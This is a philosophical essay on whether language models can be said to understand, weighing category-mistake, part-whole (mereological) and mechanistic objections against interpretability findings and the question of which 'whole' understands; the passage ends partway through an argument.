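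In a 2025 TLS review of *These Strange New Minds*, by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compared language models with libraries. Summerfield had written that each major model knows vastly more than any living person. Mitchell replied that it would be strange to say this of the Library of Congress, or to say that the library understands its books, because "knowing" and "understanding" are not appropriate categories for libraries. Although she made the comparison herself, she did not assert that a model is a sort of library. She presented that as one position in a debate within AI, where the opposing position sees models as individual minds.

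Mitchell uses the phrase "category error" for a view that Summerfield calls exceptionalism, which holds that no machine could ever have a mind. She complains that he conflates this view with doubts about today's models. Her own doubts are about today's models, so she is asking for better reasons to say that they think rather than calling the claim nonsense. She writes that models arguably have no motivations and no memory of their own experiences, and that Summerfield has not convinced her that words such as "thinking" are warranted for them.

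She points out that the choice of words can have legal consequences, since a mind that reads a book does not infringe copyright but a library that hosts pirated copies does. But the comparison with a library is flawed as an argument about understanding. If two books in a library bear on a question that neither answers, someone has to read both and work out the answer, whereas a model can often produce an answer itself. That may not be understanding, but a library can't do it, which is why hardly anyone is tempted to say that a library understands.

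Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind, argues that a thing has to be an organism with a point of view to have a mind. Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, summarises Crane's argument to him in an interview, and Crane accepts the summary. ChatGPT or Claude may be answering hundreds of thousands of people at once, and if one person produced all that text, we would suspect some kind of breakdown. On this argument, it is difficult to see how the underlying architecture could support a single perspective on the world.

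Crane argues that chatbots have no minds, so he too is claiming that it is false to attribute minds to them. His two conditions are independent, however. If a mind has to belong to an organism, chatbots have no minds, whatever their architecture. If a single point of view is what matters, Crane still has to show that only organisms can have one, and that we should look for it in the model rather than in a single conversation.

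In *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024), Luciano Floridi and Anna Christina Nobre attribute part of the confusion to words that AI researchers borrowed from psychology and brain scientists borrowed from computing. Computers now sound like brains with psychological properties, and brains sound like biological computers. "Attention", the name of a step in a transformer, could mislead in this way. But a borrowed word can still be meaningful. Floridi and Nobre expect technical terms to lose their misleading associations as knowledge improves, and people no longer think of coercion when physicists talk about "force".

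### Does the sentence behave like a category mistake?

Few of these papers show that "The model understood the question" is nonsense, so we can compare it with "The number seven is green", which everyone accepts as a category mistake.

"Seven is green" is a category mistake, and denying it sounds as bad as asserting it. But "The model didn't understand the question" sounds fine, and people say it when an answer is beside the point, then rephrase the question.

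A listener can learn what to expect from the conditional "If the model understood the question, it will point out that there is no 30 February." The conditional "If the number seven is green, it will …" has no obvious continuation. We would first have to suppose that numbers have colours, while the conditional about the model requires no such supposition.

It makes sense to ask how we know that a model understood something, whereas "How do you know that seven is green?" has no sensible answer. If the model still solves a problem after we change the names and quantities, that is evidence that it understood the problem. We would have evidence that it didn't understand a joke if it gave the same explanation after we replaced the word that carried the pun.

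The sentence about the model behaves like an ordinary claim on all three tests. But the critic can fairly reply that "The printer doesn't recognise the cartridge" passes the same tests, and nobody thinks a printer recognises a cartridge the way a woman recognises her brother. We use "recognise" in a thinner sense for machines, with its own conditions for being true. The tests therefore show that "The model understood the question" can be true or false in some sense, but not that "understood" means what it does when we apply it to people.

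Ryle's test of joining two terms in one sentence might help to tell the senses apart. "My aunt and the printer both recognised the cartridge" sounds a little like a joke, while "The student and the model both misunderstood the question" does not, at least to many people. This is only weak evidence that people use "misunderstood" in the same sense for both, because joining terms is an unreliable test of category, and someone convinced that models understand nothing may well hear the second sentence as a joke too.

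Still, a critic who says that "understand" has a thinner sense for machines now also has to explain what the full sense requires that the usual tests of whether somebody has understood would miss.

### Discovery or decision?

Putnam thought that facts and existing meanings might not settle the matter. He imagined a robot named Oscar whose behaviour fits the same psychological laws as a human being's, and asked whether Oscar is conscious. The arguments against rely on the fact that Oscar is an artefact whose maker fixed its behaviour in advance. Putnam replied that we might discover that we are artefacts too, with creators who anticipated everything we say, and we would hardly conclude that we are not conscious. He found the arguments in favour no better. He concluded that whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". In his view, we have to decide whether to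 treat them as fellow members of our linguistic community, and until we do, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false.

Putnam therefore agrees with the critic that the sentence lacks a truth value. But the critic thinks the word's meaning permanently excludes robots, while Putnam thinks it leaves open whether the word applies to them. He would extend the word to robots, because discriminating by the hardness of a body seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

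We should be careful about applying Putnam's argument to language models, because he was writing mainly about consciousness and stipulated that his robot Oscar shares our psychology. Nobody has shown that a language model does. We may still have a great deal to discover about how models differ from people before we reach a question that only a decision can settle.

A decision about how to use a word also leaves some facts unchanged. *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (National Humanities Center, 2011) considers a robot like C-3PO from *Star Wars*, whose words we would act on as we act on other people's because ignoring them would have serious consequences for us. We are free to reserve the phrase "means what it says" for beings with feelings. But words get their meanings from their place in a complex network of relations, and our decision would not change whether the robot's words have such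 a place. Similarly, if we stopped using "understand" for machines, it would still be true that one machine can apply a principle to new cases and another cannot.

Carrie Figdor thinks that scientists can extend psychological words literally to new cases without having to treat those cases as honorary persons. Her *Pieces of Mind* (2018) is about biologists who write that fruit flies decide and that neurons anticipate. Figdor argues that we should take these claims literally rather than as metaphor, partly because scientists apply the same mathematical models to humans and to other organisms. In one model of decision-making, noisy evidence for each option accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and the organism then chooses. Psychologists developed the model for human choices, but it also fits fruit flies choosing between odours, so if the model describes what deciding is, flies literally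 decide.

This seriously challenges premise 1, since it implies that the human cases from which we learned a word need not determine where it applies. It doesn't yet show that language models understand. For that we would need a comparable model of human understanding and evidence that it also fits a language model, but there is no agreed model of that kind. A sceptic can also object that a shared equation proves little, since the same equation can describe a swinging pendulum and an electrical circuit.

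Martin Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, doubts that there is one correct concept to extend. We explain a friend's anger, the result of an experiment and a step in calculus, and none of these explanations sets the standard for the others. A concept "travels" when it adapts to each practice but remains the same concept. "Understand" travels in this way, since we say that someone understands a thing well for a four-year-old but ask for something else from an expert. Following Wittgenstein, Stokhof regards understanding as an ability to act in the right way, not an inner state.

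He does not think having the ability is enough. Cheetahs run faster than people, but we don't regard them as competitors in athletics. For a machine to take part in a human practice, what it does has to matter to us, and it has to be able to make moves we did not expect but can make sense of. A pocket calculator only follows rules we gave it, and a lottery machine is unpredictable only because its results are random. In a conversation, we would want a partner who can introduce a related topic or a new perspective.

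Stokhof thinks that chatbots do not understand language as people do, because they can only talk. When we test people with words, we are usually testing for more than their ability to talk. Someone who says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but cannot find either on a map does not know where Amsterdam is. If we say that chatbots understand language anyway, we are "forking the concept". He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not both talk and act, but nothing yet determines whether that would make the concept whole again.

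Stokhof probably overstates the body's importance to understanding. Someone who can communicate only by typing can still understand a great deal, and models now run programs and operate websites as well as talk. His point about accountability is better. He holds that understanding what one says includes being willing and able to justify it and to respond to criticism. The full sense of "understand" might require this, and we can look for it in models.

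### What is left of the objection?

One version of the objection is only about how people use words. *Can machines think* observes that by a machine we usually mean something that has no private life and lacks consciousness, intelligence and will. This is why the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson could say that we may "despair of language" when we hear that wireless valves think. If machines lack intelligence by definition, it is trivial that they do not understand, but we still have to find out whether a language model is a machine in that sense. Usage has also changed since then. Many people now say that a chatbot understood or misunderstood them, so present usage no longer favours the critic.

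The version of the objection about living things is stronger, though it works best for pain, fear and hunger. To apply it to understanding, a critic has to argue that what we understand must matter to us and that things can matter only to an organism. Rosenberg gives some support for the first claim. The second is a substantial theory about purposes, and people who know what "understand" means can disagree about it.

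The defensible version of the objection concerns the conditions for using the word "understands". Saying that a person understands may well presuppose more than good answers, perhaps purposes or a readiness to answer for what one says. A critic who thinks that language models lack these can still say that they do not understand, but must then specify the condition and check whether particular systems meet it. For example, the critic could test whether a model can defend a correct answer against a bad objection, give up a wrong one for a good reason, and apply the correction to the next problem.

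## Can a part of a system understand, and what is the whole in the case of a language model?

A test of whether a model can defend its answers is a test of the whole model. Interpretability researchers mostly study its parts, and they often use psychological words for those too, saying that a feature "knows" that the subject is plural, a circuit "plans" a rhyme, or a layer "recalls" a fact. Someone who thinks that a machine could understand may still object to these sentences, on the grounds that only the whole machine could do so. According to an older argument, a machine cannot understand because none of its parts does.

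### The mill and the room

In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asks us to imagine a machine whose construction lets it think, feel and perceive. We enlarge it, keeping its proportions, until we can walk into it like a mill. Inside we find only parts pushing one another and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

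If Leibniz's visitor expects to find perception among the parts, he makes the same mistake as Ryle's visitor to Oxford. But Leibniz could reply that someone who walked around inside a clock would eventually work out from the wheels why the hands keep time, whereas nobody could work out from a machine's parts that it perceives anything. This argument is better because it concerns what the parts can explain, not just what the visitor can see. It is most persuasive about conscious perception. If understanding long division means being able to solve any new division problem, a visitor who traced the wheels of a dividing machine could work out that it has this ability.

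In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes against the rulebook and sends back the symbols it prescribes, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

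According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle infers that the room as a whole does not understand Chinese because the man, who is part of it, does not. When the man memorises everything, the system becomes part of him, and Searle infers that it does not understand because the man still doesn't. Neither inference, from part to whole or from whole to part, is valid in general. A clock tells the time although no wheel in it does, and a ship with a hole in its side is not watertight although one of its compartments may be. Searle therefore has to show that understanding is an exception. The story makes this look easier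 than it is, partly because of the scale of the computation. PaLM needs roughly two arithmetical operations per parameter for each token, so a man doing one operation a second would take more than 30,000 years to produce a single token, and it is hard to say what his failure to notice any understanding would show.

Searle also had an argument that does not depend on parts and wholes. The man knows that the English word "hamburger" stands for hamburgers, but the Chinese rules only connect symbols with other symbols. If what's missing is a link between the symbols and what they stand for, adding the rulebook to the system will not supply it.

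### The mereological fallacy

Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett object to describing the brain in terms that make sense only for the whole animal. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives several examples. Francis Crick says that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows them, Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions, and J. Z. Young that it asks itself questions.

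Neuroscientists sometimes answer that applying psychological words to the brain is just a manner of speaking. Bennett and Hacker reject this defence because the neuroscientists' explanations depend on those words. If a scientist explains how a woman sees a cup by saying that her visual cortex interprets the image, "interprets" is supposed to account for her seeing. Bennett and Hacker also think that such scientists have kept the structure of Descartes's theory and merely replaced the mind with the brain.

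Bennett and Hacker (2006) illustrate their positive view with examples in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*. They point out that an animal which sees something can move closer to see better, look under a hedge, or run away. The cortex cannot do any of this, though the animal could not do it without a cortex. Similarly, it is the aeroplane that flies, not its engines.

People often take the charge to be broader than it is. Smit and Hacker (2014), in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, explain that the mistake is strictly a single improper predication, not an invalid argument, and that they call it a fallacy only because it leads people into invalid arguments. The charge allows that some psychological words apply to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. It also doesn't rest on a contrast between minds and mechanisms, because even a clock, which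 works entirely mechanically, keeps time as a whole, and none of its wheels does. Neuroscientists can still introduce new technical terms, as long as they explain them and don't draw conclusions that follow only from the old meaning.

Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, defends the charge but thinks its name is misleading. If hands can hurt, no general rule about parts and wholes forbids us to say that brains think. He reconstructs the argument in terms of criteria, meaning evidence tied to a word's meaning and not merely found to accompany what the word stands for. A psychological word applies meaningfully only to what could meet its criteria, which Glock, following Wittgenstein, takes to be human behaviour or something like it. Brains and their parts cannot behave in such ways, so the word does not apply to them. On this reconstruction the charge is one of category mistake,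 and it depends on whether a thing could do anything that would count as understanding, whether or not it is part of something else.

### Searle's and Dennett's replies

Searle and Dennett both replied in *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007). Searle objected that the brain is part of a person's body, not of the person. If the error were about parts and wholes, he argued, it should disappear when we ascribe thinking to the body, but nobody says "My body is thinking". Bennett and Hacker answered that the relevant whole is the human being, and that a brain is part of a human being just as a dog's brain is part of a dog. This seems right, but the exchange shows that philosophers can disagree about which whole is relevant even in the human case.

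Searle's other objection was that Bennett and Hacker confuse the evidence for a mental state with the state itself, since a person can be in pain without showing it. Glock replies that Bennett and Hacker require only that some behaviour would count as showing pain, not that pain always shows. If he is right, someone can reject "The circuit understands" without being a behaviourist. But they must still hold that facts about internal organisation could never be among the criteria for understanding, which defenders of a model-based account deny.

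Dennett's reply bears more directly on interpretability. The review *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2008), which shares the volume's title, reports his claim that neuroscientists have discovered that brains do things very like deciding and believing. On this view, extending those words to brains is progress rather than a mistake. Dennett thought that part of a brain could "sort of" believe, without fully believing, that there is an open door ahead, just as a small child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor without quite knowing what a doctor is.

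Explaining a person's intelligence by an intelligent part may only move the problem inside. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, describes how Dennett avoids an endless series of little people, or homunculi. Each must do less than the system it helps to explain, until we reach jobs that a simple mechanism can do. A chess program, for example, might have a part that judges positions. That part might contain parts that count the pieces, which in turn contain parts that add one to a number. The word "judges" is useful for describing the first part, but we don't need it to describe the parts that add one.

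This answers the worry about regress, but Bennett and Hacker also complained that a theory on which the brain "sort of" believes things only "sort of" explains anything. The child meets some of the criteria for believing that her father is a doctor, since she will point to his office when asked where the doctor is, but part of a brain cannot point at anything or look puzzled when it turns out to be wrong. They add that in Dennett's sense a brain is also "sort of" an ocean, because it is grey and wrinkled and has currents running through it.

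Glock turns the complaint into a dilemma. If "sort of believes" is a psychological expression, we still need to know how it could be true of some neurons. If it means only that a process in the neurons enables the person to believe something, it makes sense, but as a figure of speech. Glock calls this a *metonymical transfer*, in which the speaker applies a word for the whole to a part and a word for an effect to its cause. Using "the crown" to mean the monarchy is an ordinary example of metonymy.

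The dilemma is effective against anyone who thinks the psychological word itself explains something, but less effective against Dennett's research method. "Judges positions" describes the job a part does for the whole program, which a list of the part's additions would not. Programmers can use the phrase to find the part and then stop using the phrase. But a word such as "scores" would serve that purpose as well.

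### "The circuit plans"

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss a case that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude, the company's model. Someone asked it for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. It is natural to say that a circuit planned the rhyme. Without the psychological word, we might say:

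*At the line break, activity along a direction associated with "rabbit" rises. Attention carries this information to later positions, where it raises the probability of words that lead to "rabbit".*

The rewritten version is longer and keeps the order of events and the causal claim, but it loses the idea of a goal. If someone plans to end a line on "rabbit", we expect them to find another way to do so when the first is blocked, and to count ending on "robin" as a failure. The first expectation can be restored as a testable prediction that the line will still tend to end with "rabbit" if researchers force an unexpected word into the middle. The second is harder to restore, because ending on "robin" has to be a failure for someone or something, and a circuit is a poor candidate.

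"The layer recalls that Michael Jordan plays basketball" is a different case. Beckmann and Butlin's account of the mechanism suggests this replacement:

*MLP layers combine the features for "Michael" and "Jordan" into one and add a feature associated with playing basketball, which attention then carries to the position where the model predicts the next word.*

The rewritten sentence no longer implies that the output is true. Nobody can recall that Jordan played professional cricket, because he didn't. But if the training text had consistently called him a cricketer, the same kind of mechanism would presumably have produced "cricket", and the rewritten sentence would describe it equally well with one word changed. "Recalls" therefore includes a judgment that the output is correct, which nobody can make by looking at the layer alone. "This feature knows that the subject is plural" has the same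 problem and a second one, because the feature does not use what it supposedly knows. The information has no effect until other components read the feature.

These words are harmless as shorthand, but they become a problem when a researcher names a circuit after what the model does and later cites the name as evidence. For example, a researcher might call a circuit a planning circuit because the model's verse looks planned, then argue that the model really plans because it contains a planning circuit. *The Metonymical Trap* (2025), a chapter in the collection *Wittgenstein and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the mereological fallacy as a mistake of attribution that can lead to fallacies of reasoning, and this circular argument would be one. The causal evidence about the "rabbit" feature is real, but calling the circuit a planning circuit doesn't strengthen it.

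### Which whole?

When a neuroscientist says that a woman's hippocampus remembers, the usual correction is that the woman remembers and her hippocampus enables her to. The woman is easy to identify, but when a researcher says that a circuit in a language model understands, it is less clear what should replace "the circuit".

One answer is that the whole is the model itself, the architecture together with its weights. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons David Chalmers gave in 2025 for not identifying the model as our conversation partner. A model in this sense is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits all its behavior. The point about simultaneous users, from Crane's interview with Arnold, also counts against this answer.

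Treating the hardware as the whole would split one conversation among several subjects and combine parts of unrelated conversations into a single subject. A company may handle one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can work on many people's conversations at the same time.

A single forward pass, the computation that yields one token, has clearer boundaries. Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that forward passes and physical implementations are the only plausible candidates for consciousness in language models. In his view, too little connects one pass with the next for anything to last through a conversation, so our impression of a lasting partner is an illusion. Whether or not he is right about consciousness, a forward pass is a bad candidate for understanding, because explaining a joke, taking back a mistake and applying a correction all take more than one token.

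Beckmann and Butlin prefer the model as it runs through one conversation, on whatever hardware, which they call a *virtual instance*. Their argument against Birch is that successive passes share much more than a transcript. At each position the model stores vectors from its attention steps, and later passes draw on them directly. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, the token at position 101 draws on 100 earlier positions through 8 heads (units of attention) in each of 80 layers:

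100 × 8 × 80 = 64,000 connections

Each of these carries 128 numbers. The "rabbit" feature affects the second line by this route, which is why Beckmann and Butlin call some of the connections quasi-psychological.

The number 64,000 measures how much the passes can transmit, but not whether any of it is psychological. Birch can also reply that the stored vectors contain hardly anything that the transcript and the weights do not already determine. When a conversation moves to another server, the usual practice is to discard the vectors and recompute them from the transcript, with almost exactly the same result. Beckmann and Butlin regard this as reconstruction of the same internal states. They can fairly distinguish what determines a state from what it does, since the line ends in "rabbit" because of the state. Their view also suits understanding better, because a conversation is long enough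 to contain the things we would test for.

It does not settle every case, such as when a service switches between models halfway through a conversation. Chalmers would count a single *thread*, because each model continues the same conversation. Beckmann and Butlin would count two virtual instances, because the second model cannot use the first one's vectors, and its own may lead to a different rhyme.

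### The assistant as a character

Users usually think they are talking to an assistant with a name and a manner, not to any of these things. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that a chatbot's replies are best seen as role play. The model has learned from text by many kinds of people, and it continues a conversation as some suitable character would. The three illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may say it has thought of one, but if the user gives up, asks for the answer and then has the program generate it again, the second answer may be a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. The character has no particular object in mind until the program generates the answer.

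On this account, "The assistant understood the joke" might be true only within the fiction. That is plausible for some mental words, since an actor can play a grieving man without grieving. But if an actor playing a mathematician finds the error in a proof that nobody has checked before, someone has really found it. The role-play account may therefore show that the character does not understand, but it does not show that nothing does. The "rabbit" case also suggests that models sometimes select a word well before they write it, so the twenty questions example is not typical of everything they do.

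Later research has made some characters look less fleeting. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, such as librarian, ghost and nomad, and averaged the activations for each role. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, 4 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, though in Llama 3.3 70B it took 19. The main direction ran from roles like the trained assistant's to fantastical ones. Beckmann and Butlin then took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and edited only the stored vectors from its own earlier turns, moving them towards the assistant. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" (Ryle's phrase) in all ten trials before the edit and a language model in all ten afterwards.

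This preliminary result from one model shows only that the earlier activations help to maintain a character, and not that the character has a mind. Still, Beckmann and Butlin think such results add two candidates alongside the virtual instance. One is the stretch of a conversation during which a single character, or *persona*, is active. The other is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona wherever it appears, so that one assistant would be present in thousands of conversations at once. They leave the choice open. The second candidate requires personas to have natural boundaries, for which there is still little evidence. It also allows one mind to believe contradictory things that different users have told it. The first implies that a new subject can begin partway through a conversation, with access to everything the previous one had stored. Beckmann and Butlin compare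 this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. People said he was "no longer Gage", but we normally consider him the same man.

There may be no single answer to what the whole is. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Shanahan suggested in 2025 that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with the context, and Jones and colleagues argued in 2026 that we can count language models at different levels for different purposes. This need not be a problem for attributing understanding, as long as speakers say which level they mean.

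### Judging the charge

Accusing a researcher of the mereological fallacy for saying that the circuit planned the rhyme implies that something larger could have planned it. Bennett and Hacker don't think any computer could. They hold that psychological descriptions of whole computers are mistaken because of the objection to machines as such, not because they commit the mereological fallacy. A critic who agrees with them about computers therefore gains little by pointing out that a circuit is only a part.

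For everyone else, the verdict depends on what counts as the whole. Writing the line takes several forward passes, so if each pass is a separate subject, no single subject both plans the line and writes it. A virtual instance lasts from the line break to the rhyme, and a user can ask it to change the last word. If virtual instances are the right wholes, the critic is correct, and we should say that the instance planned the rhyme and the circuit enabled it to do so.

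If the planner is the assistant, understood as a fictional character, then the circuit is not part of it, just as ink is not part of Hamlet, and the researcher would be confusing a character with what produces it. If the assistant is a set of mechanisms, the circuit may well be part of it.

The category-mistake objection applies to more claims if the whole is the deployed system, including its search tools, filters and stored notes. Suppose that a chatbot answers a question about yesterday's election by searching the web, reading two reports and noticing that one is out of date. If the subject that understands is the whole system, "The model understood the question" makes the same error as "The circuit planned the rhyme", because the model is only a part of that system. A critic who treats the model as the whole would not object to the sentence on these grounds.

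## Does explaining how a model works explain its understanding away?

If mechanism excludes understanding, it doesn't help to find the right whole to attribute understanding to. Whether we pick the model, one running conversation or the entire deployed system, a computation over numbers, not meanings, accounts for every output token. Understanding can then seem unnecessary to explain the output. Philosophers had this argument about people in the 1960s and 1970s.

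### The man on the ladder

The wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it back. We would normally explain the climb by what he wants and believes. Norman Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagines that scientists also have a theory of the nervous system that explains and predicts every human movement, apart from those that outside forces produce. Its laws state that whenever an organism of a certain structure is in a certain neural state, it makes a certain movement. They never mention wants, beliefs or intentions. Malcolm argues that the two explanations of the climb cannot both be true:

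1. The man's neural state is sufficient for his movements up the ladder.
2. So he would have moved in exactly this way even if he had not intended to get his hat.
3. An intention causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it.
4. So his intention did not cause his movements.

The theory covers everyone, so the same is true of everything anyone does. Malcolm adds that intentions that never affected behaviour would not be intentions, so if the theory is true, nobody intends, wants or believes anything.

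Malcolm also denies that the theory could underlie the everyday explanation without refuting it, in the way that a law about starved cells might underlie the rule that people get hungry when they don't eat. If a man wants his hat, believes he must climb a ladder to get it and has nothing against climbing, he will climb. This principle doesn't depend on facts about nerves, because if he stayed on the ground for no reason, we would say he didn't really want the hat. Neurophysiology could never prove the principle false, but it could show that it applies to nobody.

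Malcolm extends his conclusion to language. Asserting something is an intentional act, so anyone who asserts the theory provides a counterexample to it. If the theory were true, "No marks or sounds would mean anything." He does not infer that the theory is false, since scientists might conceivably confirm it. In a postscript he admits that he has not really proved that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other.

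No theory of this kind existed for people in 1968, but every language model comes with something like one, since its program and parameters fix the probability of each token. *Malcolm's Argument*, a reconstruction of the reasoning, extends it to machines: we can give a mechanistic explanation of anything a machine does, so no machine ever acts on its own purposes. If that is right, it is always false to say that a model wrote an answer because it understood the question, however good the answer is.

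### Would he have climbed anyway?

Alvin Goldman replied in 1969 that step 2 does not follow from step 1. Let N be the neural state, M the movement and I the intention.

Step 1: if N occurs, M occurs.

Step 2: without I, M would still have occurred.

Missing premise: without I, N would still have occurred.

Goldman accepted that a cause must normally be necessary for its effect. But a man's desire to get his hat can be necessary for his climbing up to it even though his brain state is sufficient for the climb, as long as he would not have been in that brain state without the desire. If he had not wanted the hat, his brain would presumably have been in a different state, and he would have stayed on the ground.

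One of Malcolm's own examples shows what the missing premise would require. A man turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric device, unconnected to the knob, opens the door. He didn't open the door, because it would have opened even if he hadn't touched the knob. Unlike with the device, we have no reason to think the neural state would have occurred without him. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* gives the related reply that causes compete only at the same level. If a man's eyelid twitches, something other than him is moving it. But if he winks, a physiologist can trace the signals from his brain to the eyelid without showing that he didn't wink.

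Goldman's reply blocks Malcolm's inference, but it doesn't show that intentions cause anything. When the air pressure falls, a barometer's reading drops and a storm arrives. It may be true that if the reading hadn't dropped, there would have been no storm, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Francis Williamson (1988), in *Mechanism and Rationality*, objects that Goldman's view similarly leaves intentions with no causal role.

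Malcolm himself noticed that if intentions merely accompanied neural states, the state that makes people climb might always have come with an intention not to climb. He rightly found this absurd. The absurdity suggests that an intention to climb is not a separate item like the barometer. Part of what makes a state an intention to climb is that it tends to produce climbing. A functionalist can then reply that the neural state plays this role, and so does what an intention does.

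Malcolm thought it meaningless to identify an intention with a brain process, because we would have to look for the intention's location in the brain. But biologists described genes by their role in inheritance long before they discovered where genes are located.

### A lesion, a wasp and twenty volumes

In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), Daniel Dennett tries to explain why Malcolm's conclusion is so tempting. His example is a man who never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and someone else suspects a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds that the cause is a tiny lesion in the man's speech centre, which rules out both explanations.

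Dennett thinks such cases mislead us because they are so simple. We also tend to give physical explanations when something has broken, so we associate them with failure. A working desk calculator's wiring makes it give 108 as the product of 18 and 6, but this is no reason to doubt the answer.

Dennett also discusses a wasp, *Sphex*, that stings a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect and then pulls it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again. She once did this forty times, which showed that her apparent care was a fixed routine. We could imagine improving the wasp to handle this trick, and then the next one. Some trick would always remain, because her mechanism is finite, but eventually we would stop calling her behaviour a reflex. Dennett therefore argues that a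 short mechanistic explanation may disqualify an action, but "twenty volumes of fine print" about a person's control system need not.

Williamson replies that it is hard to see what difference the extra detail makes. He is right that length alone makes none, since a thousand pages on an epileptic seizure would still describe a seizure. But Dennett offers a better criterion in the same essay, which is whether an input has its effect *as information* or by a short circuit. If we creep up behind someone and yell "flinch, please!" in his ear, he will flinch, but not because we asked. The noise bypasses the route by which requests normally work.

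This also answers Alasdair MacIntyre's argument that rational behaviour can't have sufficient causes because we can change it by giving reasons. As Dennett points out, giving someone a reason is itself a cause. It moves the air and then the eardrum, and it has effects deep in the brain.

The criterion also applies to another of Malcolm's cases, in which a boy runs after a ball and a technician who controls his brain could have produced the same movements. Malcolm fears that if the inner processes are the same in both cases, we will stop thinking of the boy as chasing anything. But if the ball rolls to the left, the free boy turns left because light from the ball affects his eyes and then his brain, whereas the controlled boy turns left only if the technician makes him. The brain processes may be alike at a given moment, but the free boy's running depends on the ball and the controlled boy's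 depends on the technician.

### Kim's principle

Jaegwon Kim reopened the debate in 1989 with *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion*. He defends the principle that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. Suppose one investigator reports that faulty wiring fully explains a fire, and another reports that arson does. Before accepting both reports, we would ask how they fit together, and might learn that the arsonist had tampered with the wiring. As Kim (1990) put it in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, the essay's Spanish version, having too many explanations is unstable and leads us to look for the relation between them.

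Unlike Malcolm, Kim thinks we can explain the same behaviour both mechanistically and by purposes, as long as one explanation is incomplete or depends on the other. The dependence may be reduction or supervenience, which means that there can be no difference in purpose without some difference in mechanism. If a model's understanding depends on its computation in either way, Kim's view allows us to explain its behaviour by both.

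There are several standard answers to Kim:

- Some philosophers say that the two explanations have different objects, because physiology explains the man's movements and his purpose explains his action. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, conclude that none of the usual versions of this answer entirely succeeds.
- Liu, in *A Nonreductionist's Solution to Kim's Explanatory Exclusion Problem*, accepts that there is a problem but argues that we can solve it without reducing psychology to neuroscience.
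- *Mechanism and purpose* rejects the principle outright. A mechanistic explanation illustrates how a mechanism produces its effect, while a teleological one illustrates how the means serve a goal, and each is complete in its own right.
- *Kim on Causal Exclusion* objects that Kim has no account of what makes an explanation complete and independent.

Fuhrmann and Mendonça defend the principle in *Causas excludentes*, deriving it from a similar principle about causes. They add that a mental property can be relevant to an explanation without being a cause.

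According to *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (2016), Kim later came to exclude distinct mental causes even when they depend on physical ones, because the physical cause is enough by itself. This stricter view does threaten the claim that understanding causes a model's output, but it also threatens features and circuits, which aren't the bottom level of a computer either. The switching of transistors is sufficient for every token, so a feature would never cause anything, even when deleting it changes the output. A critic who accepts this view therefore can't argue that circuits cause the output in place of understanding.

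### "Just" predicting the next token

Public arguments about language models are usually shorter than Malcolm's. One of them is the redescription fallacy. People who commit it mistake the training objective for a full description of what a model does. Millière and Buckner point out that they also overlook the later training, which rewards other things.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, add that "predicting the next token" covers many different tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is doing a sum, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is doing an exercise in logic. A model might still get either one right by rote, and we can't tell from the objective alone whether it does.

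Not every argument from a model's design is fallacious. Millière and Buckner note that theorists can prove that transformers can't solve certain problems without changes to their architecture or to how they are run. Unlike the claim that a model only predicts tokens, such a proof identifies something the model can't do.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, give the name "just an X" to a wider family of arguments, such as Gary Marcus's remark that language models are "little more than autocomplete on steroids". In its simple form, the argument moves from "it is an X" to "it is just an X", which is invalid. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is worthless. The completed form has an extra premise:

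1. Language models are text predictors.
2. Their features as text predictors fully explain all their functions.
3. So language models are just text predictors.

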